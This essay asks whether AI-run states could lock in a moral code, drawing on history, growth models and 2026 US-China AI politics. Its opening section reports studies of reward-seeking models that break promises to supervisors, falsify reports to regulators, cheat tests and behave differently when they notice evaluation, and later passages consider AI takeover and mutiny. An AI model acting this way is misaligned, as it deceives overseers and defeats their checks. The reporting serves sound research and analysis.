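Any plan for AI to enforce a moral code permanently relies on AI systems that have the chosen values and keep them. Training shapes those values, and much of it uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This can go wrong without anyone noticing, because if the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims to do what they want behaves just like one that aims only to get a high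 score.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second aim reward-seeking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score by doing something the designers did not intend. A model might notice that it could rig a software test, but decide against it only because the grader would probably catch it. This is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and the model has behaved well for the wrong reason.

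To tell the two aims apart, Højmark and colleagues further trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards one kind of behaviour and company leaders who prefer the opposite. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, because the model might have imitated that behaviour. If each copy then did what its grader supposedly rewarded, the model was reward-seeking. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test and behave accordingly.

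They first tried the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or company leaders. It usually identified the right target, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four stages of an RL run for OpenAI's model o3, which had received no safety training. Across fourteen sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead set users against company leaders, its behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

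The most important experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
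| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The 9 per cent rate is as worrying as the 87 per cent rate, because it would have misled an inspector who tested honesty only when the models had learned that the grader rewards it. Under those conditions the late model broke its promise less often than the early one, so the inspector would have concluded that training was making the model more trustworthy.

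The stored original of a fixed morality would have the same flaw. A state that mistook a reward-seeker for a loyal judge would copy it perfectly and consult it for centuries. In practice, the state's moral code would be whatever its officials believed the grader rewards, and anyone who could change that belief could change the code. Højmark and colleagues changed such a belief with about 9,000 documents. A morality enforced by such officials might be oppressive but not stable.

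The evidence is limited, coming mainly from one training run of one family of models and from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result could mean the documents failed to change the model's beliefs properly, so the Olmo result doesn't refute theirs, but it does make it harder to claim that RL always produces reward-seekers.

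Theoretical work gives some reason to expect more reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at the start. Working out what the grader will reward can help with every kind of task, so all of them can reinforce it, whereas a habit that helps with only one kind gains nothing from the rest. The AI officials of a world state would have to handle everything from tax disputes to armed revolts, so their training would be extremely varied. A toy model can't settle what happens in real training, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and such measurements could test this kind of argument.

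Other results are more encouraging for anyone who wants to choose an AI's values. OpenAI found in 2026 that reinforcement learning (RL) on realistic scenarios could make a model more truthful and more willing to accept correction, and that the improvement carried over to other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. It improved in subjects outside its training and became harder to corrupt with requests to play a malicious character. Results with other models were much weaker, which they attribute mostly to the quality of their own training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

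So developers can push a model's character in a chosen direction, but they can't yet set it precisely. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, a large model that anyone can download, refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. About one harmful request in nine therefore gets through. That may be acceptable in a commercial product, but a police force that let through one attempted coup in nine could not keep a state in power for a million years.

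Better testing might close the gap, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on it heavily. But OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman foresaw this problem and argue that testers at least as capable as the AI can work out how it might recognise a test and remove the clues. They also hope to look inside the AI, and there has been some progress on this. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up. A monitor can therefore catch some hidden reasoning, though we don't know how much this one missed.

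Most of the models in these studies come from companies racing to release useful products, whereas a world state with no rivals could spend two hundred years on the same problem. The studies are therefore weak evidence against the claim that AI could eventually enforce a morality permanently. They are much stronger evidence that a state would fail if it tried this in the next few years, which MacAskill's account treats as the dangerous period. Such a state would at first have to rely on officials whose real aims it couldn't verify.

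Setting an AI's values is a separate problem from keeping them. Keeping the original model is comparatively easy, because a stored model does not change. The o3 results suggest that problems start when a model is trained further, which the proposal to consult fresh copies of the original judge is meant to avoid. But fresh copies will not help if the developers gave the original the wrong aims.

### If nobody solves the alignment problem

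Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the difficulty of giving AI chosen values should not reassure people who fear a permanent morality. If people keep building more numerous and more capable AI systems without solving this problem, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that alignment will fail therefore can't count that 40 per cent as the chance that morality will remain open to change.

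Failure would not be good news, as the reply points out, but it would not necessarily lock anything in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. AI rulers with different aims might fight each other. They might also fail to pass on their aims to better successors, for the same reasons that we failed with them. But if one AI took power and simply copied itself, it could use the same methods of storage and error correction as a human founder. The resulting moral code might last longer than any emperor's, and no human would have chosen it.

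The reply also leaves out a middle case, in which AI systems are loyal enough to be useful but never reliable enough for anyone to trust them with permanent power. They might cheat on tests and cut corners without trying to take over, as some models do now. Governments would use them as they use fallible human officials, with audits and divided responsibilities. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would probably answer that this can't continue as AI becomes more capable, because a system that cuts corners becomes more dangerous when nobody can follow what it is doing. But it could continue if governments agreed to stop at a level of AI they could supervise. In that case, nobody would yet be able to make a moral code permanent.

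## Could one power unite the world by economic pressure or conquest?

Even with perfectly loyal AI officials, a government could not impose one morality on the whole world until it ruled all of it. The world might unite because countries agree to give up their armies, because one country becomes so rich that the others can't refuse its terms, or because one conquers the rest. Soloviev's emperor relied mostly on consent, with a little force at the end. Historical unifiers have taken longer and used much more force.

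### Prussian trade and Qin armies

In 1818 Prussia abolished its internal tariffs and began to tax goods passing through its territory. This put pressure on the small German states that Prussia surrounded, and several joined its customs system over the next decade or so. Saxony, Hanover and others set up a rival trade association in 1828. Three years later one of its members, Hesse-Kassel, joined Prussia's system, and the association broke up. The resulting customs union, the Zollverein, began in 1834 and eventually included most German states except Austria.

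The union made its members depend on Prussia without making them want a Prussian government. When Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866, Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover and most of the other large members fought on Austria's side. Prussia won within weeks and annexed Hanover. Two years later, voters in Bavaria and Württemberg still elected mostly opponents of closer union to the new customs parliament. Thirty years of shared trade had made unification easier, but the southern states joined a united Germany only during the war against France in 1870 and 1871.

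The Chinese state of Qin relied much more openly on conquest. Between 230 and 221 BC it defeated its six main rivals one after another, and its king became the First Emperor. The rivals had seen the danger for more than a century and formed several alliances against Qin. Qin's diplomats broke these up with bribes and separate deals, and the state of Qi stayed neutral while the other five fell.

The new empire standardised writing, weights and the width of cart axles, and then tried to standardise opinion. According to Sima Qian, a historian writing about a century later, the chancellor Li Si complained in 213 BC that scholars were using the past to criticise the present. The emperor agreed to burn privately owned copies of the old poems and chronicles, along with the writings of rival schools of philosophy. He spared books on medicine, divination and farming, and let the court's own scholars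 keep their libraries. Anyone who used the past to attack current policy faced execution with their family. Qin had conquered the rival Chinese states, so critics had compared it with earlier dynasties instead, and the emperor tried to prevent that too. He died in 210 BC, and rebels brought down his dynasty within four years.

Both unifiers ruled people who already shared much of their culture. The world's people share less, which would make uniting the planet harder. But the sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn (1990), in *World State Formation*, found that force was also the rule on a larger scale. He drew on a list of about twenty-three "universal empires", each of which had overcome every serious rival in its part of the world, and all of them formed by conquest rather than confederation.

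### Extrapolating from half a million states

The world has far fewer independent political units than it once had. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro put the number at about half a million in 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and 193 in his own day.

Carneiro attributed the decline to war in places that people could not leave. In the Amazon, a village that lost a war could move into unoccupied forest. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow river valleys surrounded by desert, mountains and sea, so the losers had to stay and submit. The winners combined villages into chiefdoms, and stronger chiefdoms absorbed weaker ones until whole valleys became kingdoms. He found similar conditions along the Nile and in the Valley of Mexico. Today a defeated nation, like the losers in a Peruvian valley, has almost no unclaimed land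 to move to.

As Chase-Dunn reports, Carneiro extended the trend in 1978 and concluded that a world state would almost certainly form within a thousand years, most probably by about 2300. In 2005 he said only that it would take hundreds of years, or maybe thousands.

The main objection to the forecast is that its date depends on the method. If the number of units had fallen by a constant percentage each year from half a million to 193, it would have halved about every 310 years. At that rate it would reach one in about 4350, two thousand years later than Carneiro's first date. The political scientist Rein Taagepera prefers to count an "effective number" of states, which gives more weight to large ones. This number is one divided by the sum of the squares of the states' shares. If one state had half the world's population and two others had a quarter each, the effective number would be about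 2.7. Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* gives a date of about 4000 for a single state. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) get 3700 when they measure states by area, 5000 by population, and 4600 by combining several estimates. They warn that projections are not predictions, and that a single century has often changed the number and size of states completely.

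By one count there were 54 sovereign states just before the First World War, and there are more than 190 now, mainly because colonial empires broke up. Meanwhile, international trade has grown to more than a fifth of world output. If trade generally led to political union, as the Zollverein might suggest, the number of states should have fallen.

A long-run trend is also weak evidence about the last step. When half a million villages became 400,000, no village had to fear the end of civilisation. The merger of the last two superpowers would be quite different, and there is no past case to extrapolate from.

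### Wendt's argument from recognition

Carneiro believed that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that they eventually will, because people want recognition, meaning legal standing as a person whose rights others have a duty to respect. People may have this standing in their own country, but foreigners can still kill them in a war without answering to anyone. Nations want recognition too, because their members share the nation's fate.

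Wendt describes five stages. States begin as enemies with no rights against each other. Losses from war eventually lead them to recognize one another's sovereignty, though they still fight limited wars. As weapons become more destructive and citizens less willing to die for small gains, states learn to settle disputes peacefully. An aggressor could still exploit this peace, so they promise to defend one another. But any state could withdraw from the promise and rearm, so everyone's safety still depends on the goodwill of others. Only a common authority that can enforce recognition removes this weakness, and the process therefore ends in a world state. Wendt guesses that this will happen within a hundred years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

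Wendt accepts that someone might conquer the world first. He thinks a conqueror who denied the conquered peoples equal standing would face revolts until they broke away or won recognition. He therefore expects that the final world state would not be a despotism. This is only partly reassuring, because the recognition he has in mind is thin. A government could give everybody the same legal rights and still hold them all to a moral code that nobody may revise.

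The great powers are the biggest problem for the theory, as Wendt himself says. They can already protect their citizens, restrict immigration and treat weaker countries more or less as they like, so they have little to gain from an authority above them. Wendt replies that weaker states and terrorist groups will acquire worse weapons, and that small countries will merge into new rivals. Rational great powers should then prefer satisfying these groups to living with the threat. But great powers have other options, such as better defences, stricter borders and more repression. Unless he can show that all of these will fail, Wendt has given a reason why a world state might form, but "inevitable" is too strong.

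Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that Wendt's argument both neglects human choice and relies on it. Wendt also says that larger steps forward will eventually follow any step backward. This makes his theory hard to test, because no war or collapse, however severe, could count against it.

There is a little statistical evidence for unification by consent. Graber (2015) notes in *Is Political Evolution Over?* that countries grew only modestly in the twentieth century, despite plenty of war and population growth. One explanation he considers is that political growth took a new form, as nations gave up some autonomy to join the League of Nations and then the United Nations. He found that this kind of federation was strongly associated with population density, but he had only eleven data points, one per decade, and many unrelated things rose together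 over the century. Members of both organisations also kept their armies, which a world state would have to take away.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Advanced AI might let one country become dominant without merging with the others or invading them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI does about as much thinking as people do, the combined total will start to grow extremely quickly. They estimate that ten thousand times as much research effort would produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. On current trends, they expect AI research capacity to grow at least ten-billion-fold in the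 ten years after AI matches human researchers.

They expect industry to follow. Extra machines are of limited use today because people have to operate them. If robots could build and run factories that made more robots, this limit would disappear. In one example, a factory takes two years to build a copy of itself, and 75% of factories are doing so at any time, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. They think output might eventually double in months.

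Suppose a power with 30 per cent of world output reaches this stage first. Its output doubles every year, while everyone else's doubles every five years, which would still be far faster than present growth. World output starts at 100.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| 2 | 120 | 92 | 57% |
| 3 | 240 | 106 | 69% |
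| 5 | 960 | 140 | 87% |

By the fifth year, the other countries are twice as rich as before and the leader has attacked nobody, but it produces nearly seven times as much as all of them combined. This result depends heavily on how fast the leader grows. If its output doubled every two and a half years, as in the factory example, its share of world output after five years would be only 46 per cent.

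If growth keeps accelerating, a head start can be enough for the leader to pull further ahead of its rivals, even if its policies are no better. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose output at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *t*ⁿ. A leader *c* units of time ahead on the same path has *e* to the power (*t* + *c*)ⁿ − *t*ⁿ times the follower's output. When *n* is 1, growth is exponential, and a lead of one unit always makes the leader about 2.7 times as large as the follower. When *n* is 2, the same lead makes it about 20 times as large at time 1 and 150 times as large at time 2.

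Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country with less than half of world output can't outgrow the others by cutting itself off, because they could trade among themselves and grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but it and its allies together produce more than half. A single country could also conceivably pass half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

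A bloc that did this would set a precedent that its own members could use against each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology, such as democracy, might stop the bloc from splitting. The bloc would then have a strong practical reason to protect that ideology from revision, and the ideology would be an obvious candidate for the moral code of a united world.

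A lead in output could also disappear once technology stopped improving and rivals caught up. To prevent this, the leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

### Copying, trade and nuclear weapons

Other countries can copy the leader's technology instead of inventing it themselves. If, in the example, they learn to do this after two years and from then on also double their output every year, the leader's share stays at 57 per cent. Forethought considers this kind of diffusion the most serious objection to the growth argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek built on training methods from American companies to make its R1 model, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

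The leading country's companies would probably help its rivals. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for instance, directing German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then be in Germany. A government that wanted to keep its lead would have to forbid many such deals and make its people poorer for a while. Forethought thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power or by an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian countries.

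One reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to decline once AI systems do the research, because no human researcher would know the secrets. That might protect designs and training methods, but it wouldn't stop customers from examining the products.

Supply chains also hold the leader back. No country can make advanced computer chips on its own, and chipmakers everywhere depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, and points out that a leader with more than half of world output would keep that share. If economies were doubling every few weeks, the leader could recover in a couple of months. The same loss would be ruinous at today's growth rates, so supply chains are a strong restraint at first but would become a weak one as growth sped up.

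Nuclear weapons are a different obstacle because they don't depend much on economic output. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its bombs still make an invasion extremely dangerous. Chase-Dunn concluded that nuclear weapons had made the old method of conquest impossible, since a nuclear state that was losing a war would use them. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. This is a large omission, because a nuclear power that expected to become economically irrelevant within five years would have a strong reason to threaten the leading power's data centres and factories while the threat still worked.

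Nuclear deterrence may not prevent conquest forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a state with truly effective missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. If its rivals saw this coming, they might strike before the system was ready, so the years before deterrence failed could be more dangerous than the years after.

The remaining countries could also form a coalition. European states learned to combine against any power that tried to defeat them one at a time, and both Napoleon and Hitler lost to such alliances. But Europe may be unusual. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) studied eight cases from more than two thousand years of history and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. The states that Qin conquered tried to balance against it and failed. In the growth example, a coalition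 of everyone else would start with 70 per cent of world output and have less than half within two years. It would have to act almost at once, but governments usually take more than two years to negotiate a trade agreement.

The leader might not want to govern the world anyway. Chase-Dunn observes that the Dutch, the British and the Americans each had the leading capitalist economy of their day and never tried to rule the other great powers directly. Their investors could profit by investing in rising countries, which was cheaper than conquering them. This is good evidence about commercial societies, but it may not apply to a leader whose robots supplied all the labour and who had little to gain from investing abroad.

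### America and China in late 2026

AI already appears to be accelerating AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data at the American company Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. A leading company can therefore keep some knowledge from its rivals. But the estimate concerns one company's software, and no large economy is growing at anything like the speed in the example.

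The strongest public AI models are American, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. The best Chinese models are some months behind. How much those months matter depends on how fast economic growth becomes. If two similar economies both doubled every year and one was six months ahead, it would be about 41 per cent larger than the other. If both doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as large. At present the gap is commercially valuable but far too small to let one country dominate the world.

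The technology is also spreading in both directions. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, and American companies use them because they are cheap and work well. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) that the Republican chairs of two congressional committees called this a security risk and named Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. The American government wants to sell more technology abroad. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let some countries pull far ahead of the rest, and describes a policy of American dominance that relies partly on technology exports. Exports can make other countries dependent, as the Zollverein did, but they also help those countries catch up, which a government trying to outgrow the world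 would have to prevent.

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. This is much less than a treaty, and it gives neither side a way to check what the other is doing.

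The American lead and the faster pace of research favour dominance by one power, and would favour it much more if the acceleration spread from software to factories. But the small gap between American and Chinese models, the free Chinese models, the international supply chain for chips and, above all, the two nuclear arsenals favour a balance of power. For now a balance looks more likely, because a world state needs control of weapons and territory, and America's advantage is mostly in software. If that changes, the most likely near-term result is a dominant power whose rivals keep their own governments and nuclear weapons. It could press its values on them through trade and technology, but to rule them it would need their consent or a reliable defence against their missiles.

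## Could such a state drift, fall or be overturned?

If a government obtains that consent or builds that defence, and then rules everybody under one moral code, earlier regimes suggest that it may not last. The Nazis planned a Reich of a thousand years and ruled for twelve, and Soviet rule in Russia lasted 74 years. People who expect a world state to last much longer argue that it would avoid many of the dangers that ended these regimes. Sceptics reply that states also collapse from internal causes, which ruling the whole world would do nothing to prevent.

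### Immortality without stability

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and stop anyone from departing from those values. Or nobody might take over, and competition in a stable universe might slowly make the fittest values the most common. In the second case, there would be no ruler or decree to overturn.

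Most of Hanson's objections concern the takeover, but he also disputes that the regime's values would last. MacAskill had argued that AI systems need never die, so a regime that used them could keep its values indefinitely. Hanson replies that a long life does not keep anyone's values the same. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their aims often change greatly, and software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age.

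Hanson could have made more of his software example. A program on an old disk doesn't change, but it stops working once the machines and programs around it have changed. If people keep patching it so that it still runs, it eventually becomes a different program. A stored moral code could fail in both ways, and error correction would prevent neither. A world state would have to slow change around the code, or adapt the code and risk losing it.

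Hanson also complains that MacAskill describes only one takeover that could work, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. Hanson has long doubted that this will happen. MacAskill has since described slower routes, such as a regime that secures its hold on power one term at a time, so the complaint applies less to his recent work than to his 2022 book.

A third objection concerns MacAskill's remedy, a "long reflection" in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, settles its values before taking irreversible steps. MacAskill would also limit competition between countries. Hanson thinks any central body strong enough to enforce this plan could itself lock in values, probably much sooner than competition would. He suspects that many people want such a body because they believe they already know the best values and fear that these would lose in an open contest.

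### Factions without an enemy

Wolf Tivy goes further in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, arguing that nobody can centralise enough knowledge and power to hold the world together. Any moral code relies on a simplified picture of the world, and a successful code changes the world until that picture no longer fits. His example is American liberty, a clear idea in the eighteenth century that has since become ambiguous, partly through its own success. People cope by letting their values shift, which a state meant to be permanent can't allow.

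Tivy thinks power divides for a similar reason. A ruler can't work out in advance whether an industrial or a more ecological economy will do better, so somebody has to build both. Each project then has people and resources to defend. Armies, spy agencies and large cities also develop interests of their own, even if they agree on ultimate values. A dictator can let these groups run themselves and lose touch, or try to manage every dispute personally and become incoherent. Ordinary states can unite their factions against a foreign enemy, but a world state has none. He therefore expects its factions to compete for independence and sometimes go to war, which would destroy any values that don't help them win.

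Tivy also appeals to mathematics. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent about twenty years trying to design an AI that would provably keep its values, and did not succeed. These results count against a guarantee, but a world state could manage without one. It needs a very low chance of failure in the situations it meets, and we can infer little about that chance from a theorem about all possible programs.

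Japan is a useful test of the claim about enemies, because the Tokugawa shoguns kept most foreigners out. After they crushed a revolt in 1638, the country had more than two centuries of almost unbroken peace. Regional lords kept their own lands and soldiers, but the shoguns made them spend much of their time in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. As Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes, Japan had almost completely suppressed guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853 and prompted the government to rearm. The shogunate fell in 1868, only 15 years later. Two centuries is a tiny part of a million years, but the case shows that a ruler can manage factions for a long time without a foreign threat.

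Forethought also proposes an arrangement that would meet some of Tivy's concerns. A central group of AI judges would interpret the code and settle their disagreements before announcing anything. All other AI officials would aim to do what the judges wanted, rather than follow their own understanding of the code. An agency might still want a bigger budget, but it would have no moral doctrine of its own to defend. This works best where messages travel quickly. They take a fraction of a second on Earth but years between stars, so Tivy's argument is stronger for an empire in space.

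### Whether early choices wash out

Even if a world state lasted for centuries, its effects might fade in the very long run. Suppose that in each century a world with the emperor's code has a 5 per cent chance of dropping it, and a world without the code has a 5 per cent chance of adopting it. After a thousand years, the code is 35 percentage points more likely to be in force than if the emperor had lost. After ten thousand years, the difference is only 0.003 points.

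Now suppose that the chance of dropping the code falls to one in a million per century, while worlds without it still adopt it at the old rate. After ten thousand years, the emperor's victory makes a difference of only 0.6 points, because almost every world has adopted the code whether or not he won. The morality is still fixed, since worlds that have the code almost never drop it. The wash-out objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that one person's choices will shape the distant future, but it gives little reason to expect morality to stay open.

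Forethought lists several views on which early choices would make little difference. Humanity may be almost certain to die out within a million years, or to evolve towards whatever reproduces fastest. Reflection may reliably lead everyone to the same values, which would at least replace a bad code with a better one. Or people may always be too unpredictable for anyone to tell what they will do over the next thousand years. Of these, only permanent unpredictability would keep moral codes changing. Forethought thinks this unlikely, but accepts that there are reasonable arguments for the other views. Anyone who relies on permanent unpredictability has to show that the chance of dropping a code will stay well above zero, and the best evidence is how regimes have ended so far.

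### Foreign pressure

A world state would have no foreign rivals to conquer it or to weaken it by being visibly richer. Foreign armies destroyed the Third Reich and the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their local allies attacked it. Caplan blames the visible wealth of other countries for the loss of faith among Soviet officials.

A world state could still acquire a foreign enemy if a province broke away or colonists settled beyond its reach. AI surveillance would make either very hard to prepare in secret. Hanson adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that a moral code could be fixed forever, but it would not help people living under the code in the meantime.

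### Heirs and colleagues

Stalin had scientists working on life extension, and Caplan has said that if they had succeeded, there would be an 80 per cent chance that Stalin still ruled Russia. Sandberg's estimate of the effect of ageing is much smaller (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). He fitted a statistical model to records of political leaders to see how age changes their chance of losing power, and found that dictators who did not age would rule for about sixteen years on average instead of roughly twelve.

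His explanation is that few dictators die at home in bed. Most fall to the powerful people around them. The danger is greatest just after a dictator takes power, declines as the dictator gets rid of rivals, and slowly rises again, partly because of age.

However, the average can obscure the cases that matter most. It would also rise by four years if one dictator in fifty gained two hundred years and the other forty-nine gained nothing, and a world state would need only one such ruler.

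Sandberg's estimate is also for dictators who depend on human colleagues. Suppose, very roughly, that colleagues have a 6 per cent chance of removing a ruler each year and old age has a 2 per cent chance. The average reign is then 12.5 years. Without ageing it would be about 17 years, a gain close to Sandberg's. With normal ageing but perfectly loyal AI officials, it would be 50 years. With loyal AI officials and no ageing, nothing in the example would end the reign. So we can infer little from Sandberg's four years about how much immortality would lengthen the reign of a ruler whom nobody could depose.

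Immortality might even make a regime less stable if colleagues can still depose the ruler. *Alternation through Death* discusses Venice, which elected its doges for life but usually chose old men. They took office at 68 on average, compared with 33 for European kings of the period. Venice had few coups in several centuries, perhaps because rivals could expect a vacancy soon. If a doge had not aged, his rivals would have had a good reason to attempt a coup instead of waiting.

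If a world state kept regular elections, changes of leader would depend much less on how long people live. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. But elections alone would not open a moral code to change if every candidate supported it.

When the ruler of a world state dies, the heirs have no foreign examples to influence them. AI could remove the succession altogether, either by keeping the ruler alive or by carrying on the ruler's policy after death.

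### Whether the soldiers will shoot

A regime facing a large crowd may depend on armed people being willing to shoot. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled police and soldiers but held them back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The Chinese leadership found other commanders who would, and the Communist Party still rules China.

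The commanders of a world state could refuse in the same way, though they would have no foreign country to flee to or get weapons from. Elites might also split more readily, if Tivy is right about enemies. Loyal AI soldiers would make the state much harder to overturn this way, because a ruler who controlled them would not need to persuade any general.

The people who control the AI could still quarrel. If five founders must approve its instructions together, two of them may fall out with the other three. The AI soldiers are supposed to prevent a mutiny, but they might have aims that nobody intended, as the reward-seeking models did, and could carry out something like a mutiny themselves.

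### Why revolts take everyone by surprise

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) tried to explain why some revolutions surprise even people with excellent information. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he left the country sixteen months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had told close associates that the Shah would survive. In the first days of 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that people his age would be dead before Russia had its revolution. Three days before the Tsar fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious".

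Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Let *x* be someone's private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let *S* be the share of people who seem to support the opposition. In Kuran's model, this person will publicly join the opposition if

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

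*F* is the personal benefit of being known as a supporter of the opposition, and *f* is the same benefit for a supporter of the government. Each grows with the number of people on that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer someone's public position is to their private one. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so a person may switch without changing their mind. Nobody in the model joins in the hope of changing the regime, because one person has almost no effect on the outcome.

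Helbing, in *Mentos Regimes*, gives Kuran's example of a society of ten people, who will each join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. Those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. At first one person protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. Then suppose an official mistreats one of the people waiting for two, who becomes willing to join after one. That person joins, the other person waiting for two follows, and the protest grows until it includes everyone but the tenth person, who is waiting for ten others when there are only nine.

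The average threshold has fallen only from 4.7 to 4.6. Even a survey that everyone answered honestly would have shown almost no change in people's willingness to protest, so the CIA could miss a coming revolt. Afterwards, nine people would have grievances to describe, and historians could conclude that the revolt had been inevitable.

Strict control seems to make protest rarer. Helbing compared protest counts for undemocratic countries over 2,226 country-years. His model predicts about 1.5 protests per million people a year in the most authoritarian countries and 5.6 in those just short of democracy, though regime type explained only a small part of the variation. But in his simulations, tight control of information made revolts faster and larger. In *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, Makowsky and Rubin ran another simulation and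 found that more centralised authority led to more hidden discontent and larger cascades. A world state might therefore look secure for a very long time and then collapse in weeks, though simulations are weak evidence about a kind of state that has never existed.

A world state would remove foreign broadcasts, foreign money for rebels and the example of successful revolts abroad, though such examples don't always encourage rebels. *Never out of Now* uses surveys from before and after the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. It presents evidence that the uprisings made people in some authoritarian countries criticise their government less, because they feared what might replace it. People who had accepted a world state to protect them from home-made viruses would have a similar fear from the start.

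### What AI would do to hidden discontent

Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, expected revolutions to keep surprising people, but this assumes that governments can't see what their subjects privately think. If AI could estimate everyone's threshold from their messages and movements, the government would know where to intervene. In the group of ten, it could arrest the one person willing to protest alone, and nobody else would start. Or it could frighten the person waiting for four others into waiting for six, and the protest would stop at four people.

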